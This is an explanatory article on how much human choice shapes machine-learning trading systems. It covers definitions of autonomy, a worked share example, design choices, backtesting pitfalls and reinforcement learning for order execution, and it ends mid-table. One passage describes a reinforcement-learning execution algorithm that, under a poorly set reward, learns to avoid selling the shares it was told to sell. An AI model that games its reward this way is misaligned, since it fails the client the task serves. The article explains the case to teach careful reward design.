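# Human judgement in machine-learning trading systems, and the limits placed on unsupervised models

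## What do "autonomous" and "unsupervised" mean in trading?

Algorithmic trading is the use of computer programs to buy and sell shares, futures, options and other financial instruments. Its users include banks, hedge funds, brokers acting for pension funds, and proprietary trading firms, which trade with their own money. In earlier programs, people wrote every rule by hand, for example "buy if the price has risen more than 1% in ten seconds". Many programs now also contain learned components, whose behaviour comes from fitting a model to data. People often call such systems "autonomous" and some of the models inside them "unsupervised", but both terms can mislead newcomers.

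An "unsupervised" model is trained on examples without labels, a label being the answer that a model should learn to give. The term refers only to training, and people may still watch the model very closely at work. *The absorption and multiplication of uncertainty in machine-learning-driven finance* (Hansen and Borch, 2021) describes a large European bank whose clearing division used an unsupervised neural network to spot odd trading by its clients. The head of the risk team said he would respond to an odd pattern by phoning the client and asking whether something was wrong.

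"Autonomous" is harder to define because the official definitions differ. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), following the OECD, defines autonomy as the ability to operate independently of human intervention or guidance. The Dutch Authority for the Financial Markets (AFM), the country's conduct regulator, uses a definition from a report on AI in capital markets. In its *AI in the Dutch Asset Management Sector* (2026), an AI agent is a system that can act for a user with minimal or no human intervention. This definition doesn't mention guidance, so it covers a program that trades all night untouched, towards a goal and within limits that people set last week. The OECD's definition, read strictly, excludes that program because the goal and limits are guidance.

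### One share, from data to order

The AFM's *Machine Learning in Trading Algorithms*, which came out of an investigation in 2022, uses an imaginary share called XYZ, whose price a firm wants to predict one second ahead. Stretch the horizon to an hour, give the firm a portfolio to manage, and the same share can pass through every stage of a larger system. Suppose XYZ costs €50 and the firm holds none of it. (The figures that follow are invented.)

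The firm's computers receive the order book (the list of outstanding offers to buy and sell), a record of completed trades, and the prices of related instruments. Some firms add news, satellite images or transcripts of earnings calls, as the AFM's *AI in Capital Markets* (2026) notes.

A model takes this stream as features, which are measurable quantities used as its inputs. Two are enough for XYZ. Over the past hour, buyers initiated trades in 60,000 shares and sellers in 20,000, so the imbalance is (60,000 − 20,000) / 80,000 = 0.5. The trend is the 0.2% price rise over the same hour.

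Next comes the forecast, and here the system has its learned component. Suppose that a linear regression on past data has produced this formula:

expected return over the next hour = 0.10% × imbalance + 0.25 × trend

For XYZ that gives 0.05% + 0.05% = 0.10%, or five cents a share. The system has learned only the two coefficients, 0.10% and 0.25. People chose the inputs, the horizon and the shape of the formula.

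A forecast is not yet a position. Portfolio construction is the step that turns one into the other, given risk, cost and limits. Say that buying XYZ and selling it again costs 0.04%, which leaves an expected gain of 0.06%. A standard method, mean-variance optimisation, picks the holding h, in euros, that maximises

h × μ − ½ × λ × σ² × h²

where μ is the expected return after costs, σ² is the variance of that return, and λ is a number for how much the firm dislikes risk. The best holding is h = μ / (λσ²). If XYZ typically moves by 0.5% in an hour and the firm has set λ at 0.00002 per euro, the answer is €1.2 million. The firm also has a limit of €1 million in any one share, so the target becomes 20,000 shares. Double λ, and the target falls to €600,000 although the forecast has not moved. With many shares in the portfolio, the variance becomes a table of covariances, and the purchase of XYZ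 then depends on what else the firm owns.

Sending an order to buy 20,000 shares at once would push the price up, so an execution program splits it, perhaps into ten orders of 2,000 over several minutes. Meanwhile, monitoring software compares positions, losses and the rate of orders with the firm's limits, and a kill switch can cancel open orders and block new ones. Clearing, settlement and reporting follow, and the firm may then have to reconstruct why it placed an order.

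*Agentic Quantitative Trading* (Hua, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides the work in nearly the same way. It surveys research on trading systems built around large language models (the kind of model behind chatbots) and finds that most of these systems concentrate on finding signals, the part that ends with the forecast. Systems that also handle portfolio construction, execution and risk control were still uncommon, so "AI trading system" may refer to the whole process or to only one part of it.

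The link matters because a forecast is different from a trade. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, insist on separating prediction, recommendation, decision and execution. For XYZ, the expected rise of 0.10% is a prediction, the target of 20,000 shares is a decision, and the ten small orders are the execution. If the system had displayed "buy XYZ" on a screen and waited for a trader, that would have been a recommendation.

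The AFM found that a firm might answer "no" when asked whether it uses machine learning in trading, but "yes" when asked whether its algorithms use the output of a machine-learning technique to set a price or a volatility, and both answers can be honest. In the AFM's example, the trading program is a single hand-written condition that sends a buy order if the price is predicted to be higher one second from now. The prediction can come from experienced traders' rules of thumb or from a logistic regression with 1,000 features, and the condition stays the same. The AFM calls the version with the regression "implicitly" based on machine learning. In an "explicitly" based program, the model itself picks the action, without a separate condition.

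The AFM assumes that the decision logic stays the same when a model takes over the prediction, but concedes in a footnote that one could argue the opposite. There is a good case for the opposite view. A rule such as "if up, buy" adds almost nothing to the forecast, so whatever produces the forecast determines the direction of the trade. In the larger system, the forecast still determines whether to buy or sell XYZ, but the risk setting and the position limit strongly affect how much.

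### Execution algorithms, trading algorithms and speed

An execution algorithm carries out an order that a person or another system has decided on. For example, a pension fund that wants to sell a large block of shares might use a broker's VWAP algorithm, which spreads the sale over time and aims for a price close to the volume-weighted average price (the sum of each trade's price times its volume, divided by total volume). A trading algorithm makes the investment decision and also sends the orders. In the XYZ example, the order-splitting program is an execution algorithm on its own and becomes part of a trading algorithm when combined with the steps up to the target.

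"High-frequency trading" refers only to speed, though people often use it as a synonym for "autonomous" or "unsupervised" trading. The AFM describes it as a technique for processing signals or executing orders extremely fast, which some strategies need to work. A high-frequency program can run entirely on hand-written rules, and a fund that trades once a month can rely on a neural network.

An execution algorithm may send thousands of orders without a person approving each one, and may even use a learned component to adjust its pace as the market changes, but have no influence on what its owner buys. A claim that AI "executes trades autonomously" could describe only this kind of algorithm.

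### Four ways for a model to learn

In supervised learning, the examples come with labels. The word "supervised" refers to these labels and doesn't imply that a person oversees the training. To train the XYZ forecast, the firm collects data from many past hours, records the two features at the start of each hour, and labels each hour with the return that followed. The regression then finds the coefficients that minimise the sum of squared differences between forecasts and labels.

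Unsupervised learning looks for structure in unlabelled data. The AFM's example is a firm that wants to know which shares behave alike, measured by, for example, volatility and trading volume. The firm uses k-means clustering, which sorts the shares into a chosen number of groups so that each share is as close as possible to the average of its group. Share XYZ might be grouped with other volatile, thinly traded shares. A person has to choose the number of groups beforehand and interpret them afterwards, deciding, for example, that the shares in XYZ's group need a tighter risk limit.

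Self-supervised learning takes its labels from the data itself. For example, a model could learn to predict each order in XYZ from the orders before it, with the actual next order as the label. The distinction from supervised learning is less sharp than it looks, because the hourly returns in the regression also came from market records and were not written by hand. In practice, people tend to say "self-supervised" when the prediction task is meant to teach the model general patterns in the data that the firm will later put to another use, and "supervised" when the firm wants the prediction itself.

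Reinforcement learning trains a model with a reward instead of correct answers. A market maker, a firm that continuously quotes prices at which it will buy and sell, might use it to choose where in the order book to place its next bid. The model repeatedly tries out placements in a simulator and keeps a running estimate of how much each one adds to profit in each state of the book. If the fifth-best price level has contributed most in states like the present one, the program sends the bid there. The programmer writes the list of possible actions and the reward, but does not know beforehand which action the program will take. That makes reinforcement learning the natural candidate for an "explicitly" learned trading algorithm, though the AFM found no use of it among the firms it studied in 2022.

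### Three jobs for people

People can stand in three different relations to a running system, and a great deal of confusion comes from treating them as one.

Humans can approve each trade. Finance Magnates' 2026 trade-press report *Finance Firms Keep 87% of AI Use Cases Internal* gives the example of Your Bourse, a trading technology supplier that opened its trade server to AI programs but requires a human to confirm actions such as hedging or closing a position.

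People can watch the system and intervene, but it trades unless someone overrides it or uses the kill switch. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) calls systems "semi-autonomous" if they make a range of decisions alone but involve people in the critical or ambiguous ones. These systems combine monitoring with human approval.

People can instead set goals and limits in advance, by choosing what the system should maximise, which instruments it may trade, how much it may hold and when it must stop. λ and the €1 million cap are examples from XYZ. Someone who exercises control only in this way may be absent for every trade.

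A system can therefore be fully autonomous in the sense that no one approves its trades, even though people set all its goals. In *The Control Layer Behind Rule-Following Agents Trading Across Market Conditions*, Naja, Odtallah and colleagues (2026) describe such a system at their own company, Hygentra AI. The company ran four trading agents on cryptocurrency and other markets from February to August 2026 and recorded 2,627 closed positions, 82% of them simulated against live prices. For each trade, a language model chooses the instrument, the direction and the prices at which to cut a loss or take a profit, and a separate engine enters and exits the position. The process they describe has no step where a person approves the trade. But people gave each agent its strategy, its risk rules and a maximum of five open positions, and the company says it does not claim unsupervised autonomy, using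 "unsupervised" in its everyday sense.

The assigned strategy may have mattered a lot. The agent with a reversal strategy, which bets that a price move will turn round, gained an average of 0.84% per trade over 178 trades, while the agent with a momentum strategy, which bets that a move will continue, lost an average of 0.04% over 1,507. Six months of mostly simulated trading is too little to show whether the better result came from the strategy or from luck. People could also undo the limits by changing settings. For part of August, a configuration flag switched off the engine's automatic exits, both for cutting losses and for taking profits.

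The reverse arrangement is also possible. Software could generate its own strategies and propose trades to someone who approves each one, knowing little about where it came from. Most surveys would count that system as supervised, even though the person approving trades would contribute less judgement than the people at Hygentra.

Trading without any of the three does not seem to be common. The AFM wrote in April 2026 that fully autonomous trading by AI agents was not widespread and typically remained subject to approvals and governance that people had designed. This is a supervisor's judgement in an exploratory study, which gives no count, but it is stronger evidence than a forecast. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) forecasts that most institutions will settle for "bounded autonomy", with agents that prepare orders and analyse trades but do not start large-scale trading by themselves.

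### Why the evidence is thin

Counts are rare because the best evidence, the source code of trading algorithms, is secret. Hansen and Borch report that firms guard it fiercely and that academics cannot access it. The remaining evidence is mostly people's descriptions of their own systems.

Interviews give the most detail. Hansen and Borch's team spoke to 182 people in the industry between late 2017 and late 2020, 45 of whom were applying machine learning or had done so. Such interviews can show that a practice exists somewhere and how the people involved explain it, but not how common it is. For example, 12 of the 45 discussed overfitting (when a model fits the accidents of past data), but this counts only the people with whom the subject came up and does not estimate how many firms worry about it. The researchers promised interviewees anonymity and do not share the data, so outsiders cannot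 check their interpretation. The interviews also ended before trading agents built on language models appeared.

Surveys by regulators cover many more firms, but in less depth. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) and some national regulators surveyed firms in the third quarter of 2025 and received 728 responses, 319 of them from Portugal and Malta, according to ESMA's *AI adoption and trends in securities markets* (2026). The Netherlands, where the AFM did its work on high-frequency firms, is not among the six countries with the most responses, and only 12% of respondents had more than 250 staff. Counting firms also gives a small adviser the same weight as a firm that trades enormous volumes. Finance Magnates reports that ESMA asked each firm for at most three main uses of AI, so a modest model within a larger trading system could easily go unlisted.

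The AFM's 2022 investigation examined trading much more directly, through questionnaires and then interviews with the firms' own experts. It covered a sample of high-frequency firms under Dutch supervision, and the AFM warns that the findings do not represent high-frequency trading in general and may date quickly. The Bank of England's survey is too broad to provide a figure for trading. It found that 2% of AI uses had fully autonomous decision-making, but it covered all of finance, from fraud detection to customer service. The survey is also getting old, and the UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* mentions that work on an update is under way.

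Company statements deserve the most suspicion, because firms with a profitable method have reason to keep quiet and firms seeking investors or customers have reason to exaggerate. The AFM warns of "AI washing", false or inflated claims about a company's use of AI. The American securities regulator has already brought cases over such claims. Company statements are good evidence of what a company is willing to claim in public, and somewhat better evidence when the claim doesn't benefit the company. Naja and colleagues complain that companies release partial figures that outsiders can't recompute, and they published their own trade records in response. Outsiders can use those records to recalculate profits and losses, but not to find out whether a person intervened without leaving a trace.

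Unlike any of these, academic prototypes are open to inspection, but firms seldom run them. Hua and colleagues found that most of the evidence on language-model agents that execute orders comes from backtests (simulations on past data), replays of historical markets or dry runs, with little testing against the costs and liquidity of a live market.

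## Which choices do people make before the system trades?

Trading firms keep their code secret, but researchers can use market data to measure how much a design choice matters. They build the same kind of forecasting model in many ways and compare the results. These experiments show how much two reasonable designers' results could differ, but not which options firms pick.

Experiments can't settle every choice in advance, because finance has too little data. In *How can machine learning advance quantitative asset management?*, Blitz, Hoogteijling and colleagues (2023) note that ten years of history contain 120 independent months but only ten independent years. A firm deciding whether to forecast a month or a year ahead therefore has very little data for testing the longer forecast.

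The table lists ten choices for a system like the one that traded XYZ.

| Choice | What people fix | What the data then determine |
|---|---|---|
| Market and horizon | What to trade and how far ahead to forecast | How predictable that market was in the past |
| Data | Sources, start date, treatment of gaps and errors | The recorded values |
| Features | Definitions and time lags | Each feature's value and its weight in the forecast |
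| Label | Which return to predict, and relative to what | The label of each past example |
| Loss function | The formula that scores a forecast in training | Which coefficients score best |
| Architecture | Type and size of model | The coefficients inside it |
| Validation | How to split the data and what score to use | Which candidate wins |
| Risk model | Method and length of history | Volatilities and correlations |
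| Cost model | Formula for fees and price impact | The size of each cost |
| Position limits | The caps | Whether a cap takes effect |

### Market, data and features

The choice of market can change what the model has to work out. Voleon, a hedge fund that was among the first to build its trading on machine learning, trades shares, corporate bonds and futures. In Masters in Business' *Transcript* of a 2023 podcast interview, its co-founder Jon McAuliffe explains that corporate bonds have no live price feed like the one for shares. Before Voleon can predict where a bond's price will go, it must estimate what the price is now, using recent trades, dealers' quotes and information about the issuer. (McAuliffe's account is a company statement.)

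The choice of how far ahead a model forecasts affects trading costs. Models that forecast shares one month ahead earned high returns before costs, according to *The term structure of machine learning alpha* (2023), from the asset manager Robeco, but they were profitable mainly before 2004. They trade often, and costs reduced their returns much more after that. Models that forecast three, six or twelve months ahead did considerably better after costs. Robeco sells this kind of investing, so it has an interest in the subject, though the finding makes one-month forecasts, the most common academic set-up, look worse.

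McAuliffe says that Voleon will consider any data that could plausibly bear on how prices form. Someone has to judge what is plausible, and a small research team also has to decide what to try first. McAuliffe gives the example of weather, which may matter for commodity futures but rarely for shares.

Even a familiar feature needs a careful definition. *Artificial Intelligence in Equity and Crypto Markets* (2026), a review, counts feature definitions, accounting lags and the treatment of very small companies as part of the model. An accounting lag is the delay between the end of a company's financial year and the day investors learn the results. Suppose a database files XYZ's 2025 profit under December 2025, but the company published it in March 2026. A designer who forgets the delay lets the model trade in January on a figure that nobody outside the company had. The designer can't detect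 this mistake from the data, because its only visible effect is a better backtest result.

### Label and loss function

The label is the return that followed, measured against a benchmark that a designer has to choose. Suppose XYZ rises 3% in a month when the whole market rises 4%. If the benchmark is cash, XYZ did well and training pushes the model towards similar shares, but if it is the market, XYZ trailed by one percentage point and training pushes the model away from them.

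Blitz and colleagues describe a similar problem with countries. If a model receives each company's country as a feature, and American shares happened to do best in the training years, it may learn to predict higher returns for shares simply because they are American. A designer who doesn't want this can label each share with its return relative to other shares in the same country.

The loss function is the formula that training tries to minimise. The regression for XYZ used squared error, which leaves out the risk of the resulting portfolio. Blitz and colleagues compare two signals. The first earns an extra 3% with 6% volatility, and the second earns 2% with 2% volatility, so their Sharpe ratios (return divided by volatility) are 0.5 and 1.0. Standard training may favour the first signal, but an investor who can borrow cheaply could triple the position in the second and earn 6% with the same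 volatility as the first.

A designer can train a model directly on the Sharpe ratio. *DeePM* (2026) trains a neural network to maximise the Sharpe ratio of returns after costs, on the grounds that a portfolio manager's job is to earn as much as possible per unit of risk. The drawback is that the model has fewer examples to learn from. With 2,000 shares and 120 months, training on squared error uses 240,000 errors, while training on a portfolio's Sharpe ratio uses only 120 monthly returns.

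These formulas can also go wrong in ways that are hard to foresee. *Finance-Grounded Optimization For Algorithmic Trading* (2025) proposes loss functions based on the Sharpe ratio, profit and maximum drawdown (the largest fall from a peak). One version adds a penalty for forecasts that differ from actual returns. According to the paper, when the average gap between forecast and return turns negative, this penalty can reverse the direction of training and worsen the model's Sharpe ratio.

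### Architecture

A designer must also decide how flexible the model should be. *Diversification Across Predictors* (2026) splits the true relationship between features and expected returns into two parts:

g(x) = g_L(x) + g_NL(x)

Here x stands for the features, g_L for the best straight-line approximation and g_NL for everything that the straight line misses. A linear model has few coefficients and can estimate them well, but it misses g_NL entirely. A neural network can capture both parts, but it also fits some of the noise, which adds an error with a variance roughly proportional to

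(p / T) × σ²

where p is the network's effective number of parameters, T the length of the history and σ² the variance of the noise. Doubling the number of parameters doubles this error, and doubling the history halves it. In share returns the noise is much larger than g_NL, so a network can easily lose more by fitting noise than it gains from the extra pattern.

A longer history also has a drawback, because markets change. Blitz and colleagues compare this to image recognition in which all cats turn into dogs as soon as the algorithm has learned to recognise a cat. *The Nonstationarity-Complexity Tradeoff in Return Prediction* (2025) divides prediction error into three parts, caused by a model that is too simple, too little data, and data recorded under different conditions. A longer history provides more data, but some of it reflects older conditions. The designer therefore has to choose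 the model and the training window together, and the best pair depends on how much the market is changing, which nobody knows in advance.

Practitioners seem to prefer simple models. *The Virtue of Simplicity* (2020), an interview study of people who build machine-learning models for trading, found that they use Ockham's razor, the rule against adding anything unnecessary, to limit complexity and keep some control over the model. *Artificial Intelligence in Equity and Crypto Markets* also reports that fairly shallow neural networks can suit noisy financial data better than deeper ones. Ockham's razor is a rule of thumb, and designers still need considerable judgement to decide what is necessary.

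### Held-out data

The most complex model will nearly always look best on the data that produced it, because it can fit the noise as well as the signal. McAuliffe describes a simple remedy. Before anyone looks at the data, researchers set aside a random half of it. They use the other half to build as many prediction rules as they like, from very simple to very complicated. Then they stop changing the rules and score each one on the half they set aside.

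The results form a U shape, with the best rule somewhere in the middle. The simplest rules do badly because they miss part of the signal, and the most complex because they fit noise. People decide how to hide and reveal the data, and performance on the hidden data then determines how complex the rule should be.

But if researchers score 100 frozen rules on the hidden half and pick the best one, its score is probably due partly to luck. To learn how good that rule is, they need more data that played no part in the choice. This is why Blitz and colleagues distinguish validation data, which help to set up the model, from out-of-sample data, which are used only to judge it.

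Developers sometimes choose a system's settings using the same data they use to test it. *Evaluating LIM Trading Agents* (2026) gives the example of FinMem, a trading agent whose developers chose the risk setting that earned the highest cumulative return in the test period. No future prices had leaked into the model, but the reported return was still a biased guide to how the agent would do later.

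How researchers split the data also matters. Shares tend to move together, so if researchers train a flexible rule on half of Tuesday's shares and test it on the other half, it can learn how the market moved on Tuesday and score well for that reason. Splitting by date, with the most recent years held back for testing, largely avoids this, but the model then has to learn from older data. McAuliffe introduced his version as "a little scenario", so Voleon may well split its data more carefully in practice.

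### From forecast to position

At Voleon, portfolio construction combines the predictions with a risk model and a market impact model. The risk model estimates how much prices move and how closely they move together, and the market impact model estimates how much the firm's own trading moves prices.

Suppose a system holds none of a share and forecasts a return of m over the next period. The share's volatility is s, each euro of trading costs a fraction c, and the firm's risk aversion is L. The rule from the XYZ example, with the position w as a fraction of capital instead of an amount in euros, then gives

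w = (m − c) / (L × s²)

if m exceeds c, and otherwise the system buys nothing. Boyd, Johansson and colleagues (2024), in *Markowitz Portfolio Construction at Seventy*, give a version for many assets, with a symbol γ that equals half of L.

Let the forecast m be 0.2% and the volatility s be 2%, so that s² is 0.0004.

| Risk aversion L | Trading cost c | Cap on the position | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
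| 5 | 0 | none | 100% of capital |
| 10 | 0 | none | 50% |
| 5 | 0.15% | none | 25% |
| 5 | 0 | 10% | 10% |

The forecast is the same in every row, but the largest position is ten times the smallest. Editing one line of a settings file could change the position more than years of improvements to a firm's learned component.

The risk model affects the position through s, the volatility estimated from past data, and the designer chooses how far back to look. If the designer uses a turbulent month and gets 3% instead of 2%, the position in the top row drops from 100% to 44%.

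Costs also affect whether the system trades. With L at 5 and c at 0.15%, buying is worthwhile only when the system holds less than 25% of its capital in the share, and selling only when it holds more than 175%. Between those levels it does not trade. With c at zero, it would return to exactly 100% every time the price moved.

McAuliffe says that the price moves Voleon predicts are about as large as the moves its own trades cause, so the firm could lose its whole expected profit if its cost model is wrong. In his view, quantitative hedge funds fail most often because they misjudge how much they move prices.

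Even the simulation software can affect the measured result. *Implementation Risk in Portfolio Backtesting* (2026) ran the same strategies with the same data and cost specification in different simulation programs, and got different results. The differences came from how each program handled trading costs, and they were large enough to matter for strategies with high costs.

Boyd and colleagues divide the numbers in such a calculation into data, which people observe or forecast, and parameters, which "we choose" to improve performance, reflect the manager's preferences or comply with the law. Return forecasts and the risk model are data, while the target risk, the limits on positions and trades, and the weight given to costs are parameters. They concede that the line isn't sharp, and the margin of error on the forecast is a good example. If the designer thinks the forecast of 0.2% could be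 wrong by 0.05% and plans for the worst case, the position in the top row falls to 75%. Boyd and colleagues put this margin among the parameters because people are closer to choosing it than measuring it.

The forecasts also depend on people. Harry Markowitz, who founded this method in 1952, did not specify how investors should produce them. When practitioners asked him, he replied, "That's your job, not mine."

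The bluntest parameter is a cap on each holding, which applies however attractive the holding's forecast looks. *Simple Portfolios that Deliver Consistent Decent Returns* (2026) uses one, for example, to keep crypto at a few per cent of the portfolio. It also limits how much a position can change in one trade. Without that limit, one negative forecast would sell the whole position, even though forecasts are noisy.

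Some limits come from the firm's customers. Asked whether inflation and interest rates were useful inputs, McAuliffe said that Voleon does not hold portfolios exposed to them. Its clients are institutions that already have as much exposure as they want to the market as a whole and to well-known factors such as value (buying shares that are cheap relative to company accounts), so they want returns that move independently of what they own. McAuliffe called this "a business decision". A model could not have found it in price data, because it depends on what Voleon's clients already hold.

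### How much do the choices change the results?

Chen, Hanauer and Kalsbach (2024), in *Design Choices, Machine Learning, And The Cross-section Of Stock Returns*, measured this on a large scale. They took seven choices on which published studies disagreed:

- the algorithm
- the return to predict
- whether to predict a number or a category such as "outperformer"
- whether to use a predictor only after academics had published it
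- whether to narrow down the list of features first
- whether the training window should keep growing or move forward at a fixed length
- which shares to train on

The researchers trained a model for each of the 1,056 combinations of eleven algorithms, three kinds of return and two options for each of five other choices (11 × 3 × 2⁵).

All the models used the same 207 predictors for American shares, in monthly data from 1957 to 2021. Each month, every model ranked the shares, and the test simulated buying the top tenth and betting against the bottom tenth. The simulation covered 1987 to 2021. The worst design earned an average of 0.13% a month and the best 1.98%, and Sharpe ratios ranged from 0.08 to 1.82. Quantpedia's *Design Choices in ML and the Cross-Section of Stock Returns*, which quotes the study at length, reports that one dollar would have become $0.94 with the worst design and $2,652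 with the best.

Chen and colleagues judged the size of this spread by comparing it with the standard error, which describes how much a result could vary because history provides only one sample. *Non-Standard Errors* (Korajczyk, Murphy and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "non-standard error" for the variation that arises because researchers analyse the same data differently, and reports a lot of it among 164 teams who tested the same hypotheses. Among the 1,056 models, the non-standard error was 1.59 times the standard error, so the choice of design added more uncertainty than having only one history to learn from.

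The dollar figures need more caution. Robeco's *Better by design* (2024), the asset manager's own article on the study, says in a footnote that the returns are hypothetical and leave out trading costs. All the models also did worse in recent years, particularly after 2004.

Part of the best design's return comes from hindsight, because the design could use predictors before they were published. An investor in 1987 could not have known which predictors academics would later find in the records. Models that could use a predictor only after its publication earned 0.52 percentage points a month less. Returns from such predictors also tend to shrink after publication.

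The range may also be too narrow, since Chen and colleagues did not vary the sample period, features or portfolio construction. A parallel study by Vaibhav Lalwani, Vedprakash Meshram and Varun Jindal covered some of these choices. According to Quantpedia's *The Impact of Methodological Choices on Machine Learning Portfolios*, they compared 1,152 strategies and found that results depended heavily on whether very small companies were included and whether shares were weighted equally or by market value. Leaving out the smallest companies and weighting by value reduced the variation but did not remove it. The effect of one choice can also depend on another. Longer training windows raised the average monthly return of neural network models from 0.87% to 1.41%, but that of boosted tree models only from 1.41% to 1.45%.

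A large effect from design choices does not prove that the designers are skilled. A Robeco employee co-wrote the 1,056-model study, and the company's article presents the result as a reason to value its 20 years of experience. The result would support that claim if experienced designers reliably picked the better combinations beforehand, but the study did not test whether they do. It shows that design choices matter a great deal, including those made by convention or by accident.

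### Does automatic tuning remove the choices?

People no longer have to try settings one by one for much of this work. In a grid search, a program trains the model with every combination of the listed settings and keeps the combination with the best score on the validation data. One could argue that the design then depends on the data instead of human judgement.

In *On Evaluating Loss Functions for Stock Ranking*, Kwiatkowski and Chudziak (2025) compared eight loss functions by using each to train the same kind of neural network to rank 110 large American companies. For each loss function, a grid search set the size of the network, the learning rate and other details. The eight versions ranked shares about equally well, with average correlations between predicted and actual order of 0.073 to 0.077. But the simulated returns of a portfolio of the five top-ranked shares ranged from 14.8% to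 16.2% a year.

A program could also search over the loss functions, but a person would have to choose the score used to compare them, and the best design depends on that score. A loss function that requires a clear gap between better and worse shares gave the highest return and Sharpe ratio. Another, BPR, gave the smallest maximum drawdown, at 15.8%, and a third, RankNet, gave the best ranking.

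The size of the effect in this experiment is doubtful. The test period was the last 15% of a ten-year history, or about a year and a half, but the reported cumulative returns of 79% to 89% would take more than four years to earn at the reported annual rates. Differences of about one percentage point could also be luck. People would still have to pick a score even if those figures were wrong.

Designers who automate feature selection still have to choose the selection method, and that choice can change which features the system uses. *Variable selection for minimum-variance portfolios* (2025) applied several machine-learning methods to 4,610 predictors, including squares and products of company characteristics, and the methods selected different ones.

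AI agents can make even broader choices, because they can write their own analysis from scratch. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, gave 150 agents the same ten years of trading data for a large American share fund and asked them to test the same six hypotheses about the quality of the market. The agents' answers differed, which suggests that there was no single best method or that the agents could not find it. The middle half of their estimates of annual growth in trading volume spanned 10.7 percentage points. Nearly all of that disagreement came from whether an agent counted volume in dollars or in shares, and among agents that made the same choice the spread was at most 0.25 points.

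Written reviews by other AI agents left the disagreement almost unchanged. It shrank sharply only when the agents saw the five top-rated reports, mostly because they imitated those reports. Each of the two AI models in the experiment also consistently tended to use particular measures, so whoever picked the model had already influenced the method. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) found similar disagreement in other subjects, where identical data produced both positive and negative estimates. Neither study had agents build a trading system, but designing one involves many similar choices of measure and method.

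Automatic tuning reduces the human role in some places. A designer who lets a program choose anywhere from one to five layers has less influence on the network than one who insists on three, and widening the range reduces that influence further. Some of the choices people give up this way may not matter much. In the study by Chen and colleagues, narrowing the list of features in advance had little effect on returns.

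A program that maximises backtest returns would drop the rule against using unpublished predictors, because the rule lowers those returns by 0.52 percentage points a month. It would then select a system whose record depends partly on knowledge that nobody had at the time. The problem doesn't show up in the backtest score, so a person has to rule out those predictors before the search begins.

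## What does the learned component decide once the system is trading?

At the four large Dutch proprietary traders that the AFM studied in 2022, learned components mostly predicted prices, and hand-written code turned the predictions into orders. According to the AFM's summary of the study, *Proprietary traders make large-scale use of machine learning in trading algorithms*, 80% to 100% of the firms' algorithms for liquid, standardised instruments such as shares and futures relied on machine learning.

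That range is a share of algorithms, and it includes both those whose models set the price of every order and those whose models supply one number among many. How much a model decides depends on what its output can change. In options trading, for example, the firms relied less on machine learning to price their orders but still used it heavily to set parameters such as volatility.

### Forecasts with fixed actions

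The models the AFM found ranged from linear and logistic regressions to neural networks and tended to have hundreds or thousands of features. Many of these features were variations on one another. A firm might give its model the imbalance of the order book over the last microsecond, the last ten microseconds and the last twenty. Recent data predicted prices better than older data, and the models did not rely on the finances of the company behind the share.

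Programmers had written the few possible actions in advance: sending an order to buy or sell, changing an existing order, or cancelling it.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that a market maker's model estimates that a share of XYZ is worth €50.02. A hand-written rule bids one cent below the estimate and offers one cent above it, at €50.01 and €50.03. When a burst of selling lowers the estimate to €50.00, the program cancels both orders and sends new ones at €49.99 and €50.01. The rule triggered the cancellation, but both new prices depend on the model. People chose the one-cent margin, which determines what the firm earns when it buys from one customer and sells to another.

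Like most of the algorithms in the study, this one is what the AFM calls "implicitly" based on machine learning, because a hand-written rule, not the model, chooses the action. Learned models can still have a large role, since the AFM's definition allows an implicit algorithm to use them to set an order's price, its size and how aggressively to trade. If it uses them for all three, the hand-written rule does little more than combine their outputs.

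The algorithm's behaviour can also change while the hand-written part stays the same. Firms regularly update the weights in their models, so the market maker may respond differently to the same order book after an update. The AFM asks, but does not answer, when an updated algorithm becomes a new one, which matters for the tests that firms have to run.

These findings come from firms that mainly did market making and arbitrage (profiting from price differences between related instruments) over extremely short horizons. A model that predicts the next second has an enormous number of examples to learn from, and its predictions can be checked almost at once. A fund that holds shares for months has neither advantage, so it may use its models differently.

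### What proprietary traders use AI for

The AFM's later survey covered many more firms in less detail. In the first half of 2025, it put 37 mostly closed questions to Dutch investment firms, fund managers, proprietary traders, trading venues and custodians, and 323 of them answered. The AFM published the results in April 2026. Of the 36 proprietary traders, 26 used AI or planned to within a year. Of those 26, 73% used it to gather information, 65% to tune the parameters of trading algorithms, 62% to improve trading strategies and 62% to predict prices.

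If the base is those 26 firms, the percentages correspond to 19, 17, 16 and 16 firms, and 44% of all the proprietary traders who answered use machine learning for price prediction. This figure is not directly comparable with the 80% to 100% from 2022, which was a share of algorithms at four large firms, while the survey counts firms of every size.

Tuning is the most interesting of these activities because it affects choices that people might otherwise make by hand. Suppose a model resets the market maker's margin every morning, to one cent after a calm day and three cents after a turbulent one. The designer then picks only the range in which the margin may move and the quantity that the tuning should improve. The survey does not show how often firms retune or whether anyone approves the new values. Approval matters because a trader who reviews the margin each morning and sometimes rejects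 it still makes the decision, whereas one who only finds it in a log file does not.

### When the model chooses the order

Reinforcement learning removes the hand-written step between a prediction and an order, because the program takes whichever action has the best estimated result. In the simplest form, that estimate changes after every attempt according to the rule

new estimate = old estimate + α × (result − old estimate)

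where α, the learning rate, is a number between 0 and 1. (Fuller versions also count the value of the situation in which the action leaves the program.)

Suppose a broker's execution algorithm has to sell 2,000 shares of XYZ for a pension fund within a minute, and can either wait or sell at once. When buyers are scarce, it estimates that waiting will cost €8 and selling at once €10, so it waits. The price then falls, and the sale costs €18. With the learning rate α at 0.1, the estimate for waiting rises to 8 + 0.1 × (18 − 8) = €9. Two more €18 results raise it to €9.90 and then €10.71. From then on the algorithm sells at once when buyers are scarce, although nobody has edited a rule.

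People choose the possible actions, the reward (here, a low cost), α, and how to describe the situations. They also decide whether the algorithm keeps learning from real orders or stops after training in a simulator. If it stops, its behaviour is as fixed as a hand-written program's.

The designer has to choose the reward carefully. If it counts only the cost of the shares that the algorithm sells, the algorithm can bring that cost to zero by selling nothing. The designer therefore has to add a charge for shares left unsold at the end of the minute. If this charge is €5 for the whole block, the algorithm will still learn to leave the shares unsold, because selling them costs €8 or more. A designer who trains a model to forecast prices can also pick a bad label, but a hand-written rule would still make the program finish the order.

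Reinforcement learning produces a policy, which maps situations to actions. The table compares this arrangement with a forecast followed by a hand-written rule.

| Decision | Forecast and hand-written rule | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
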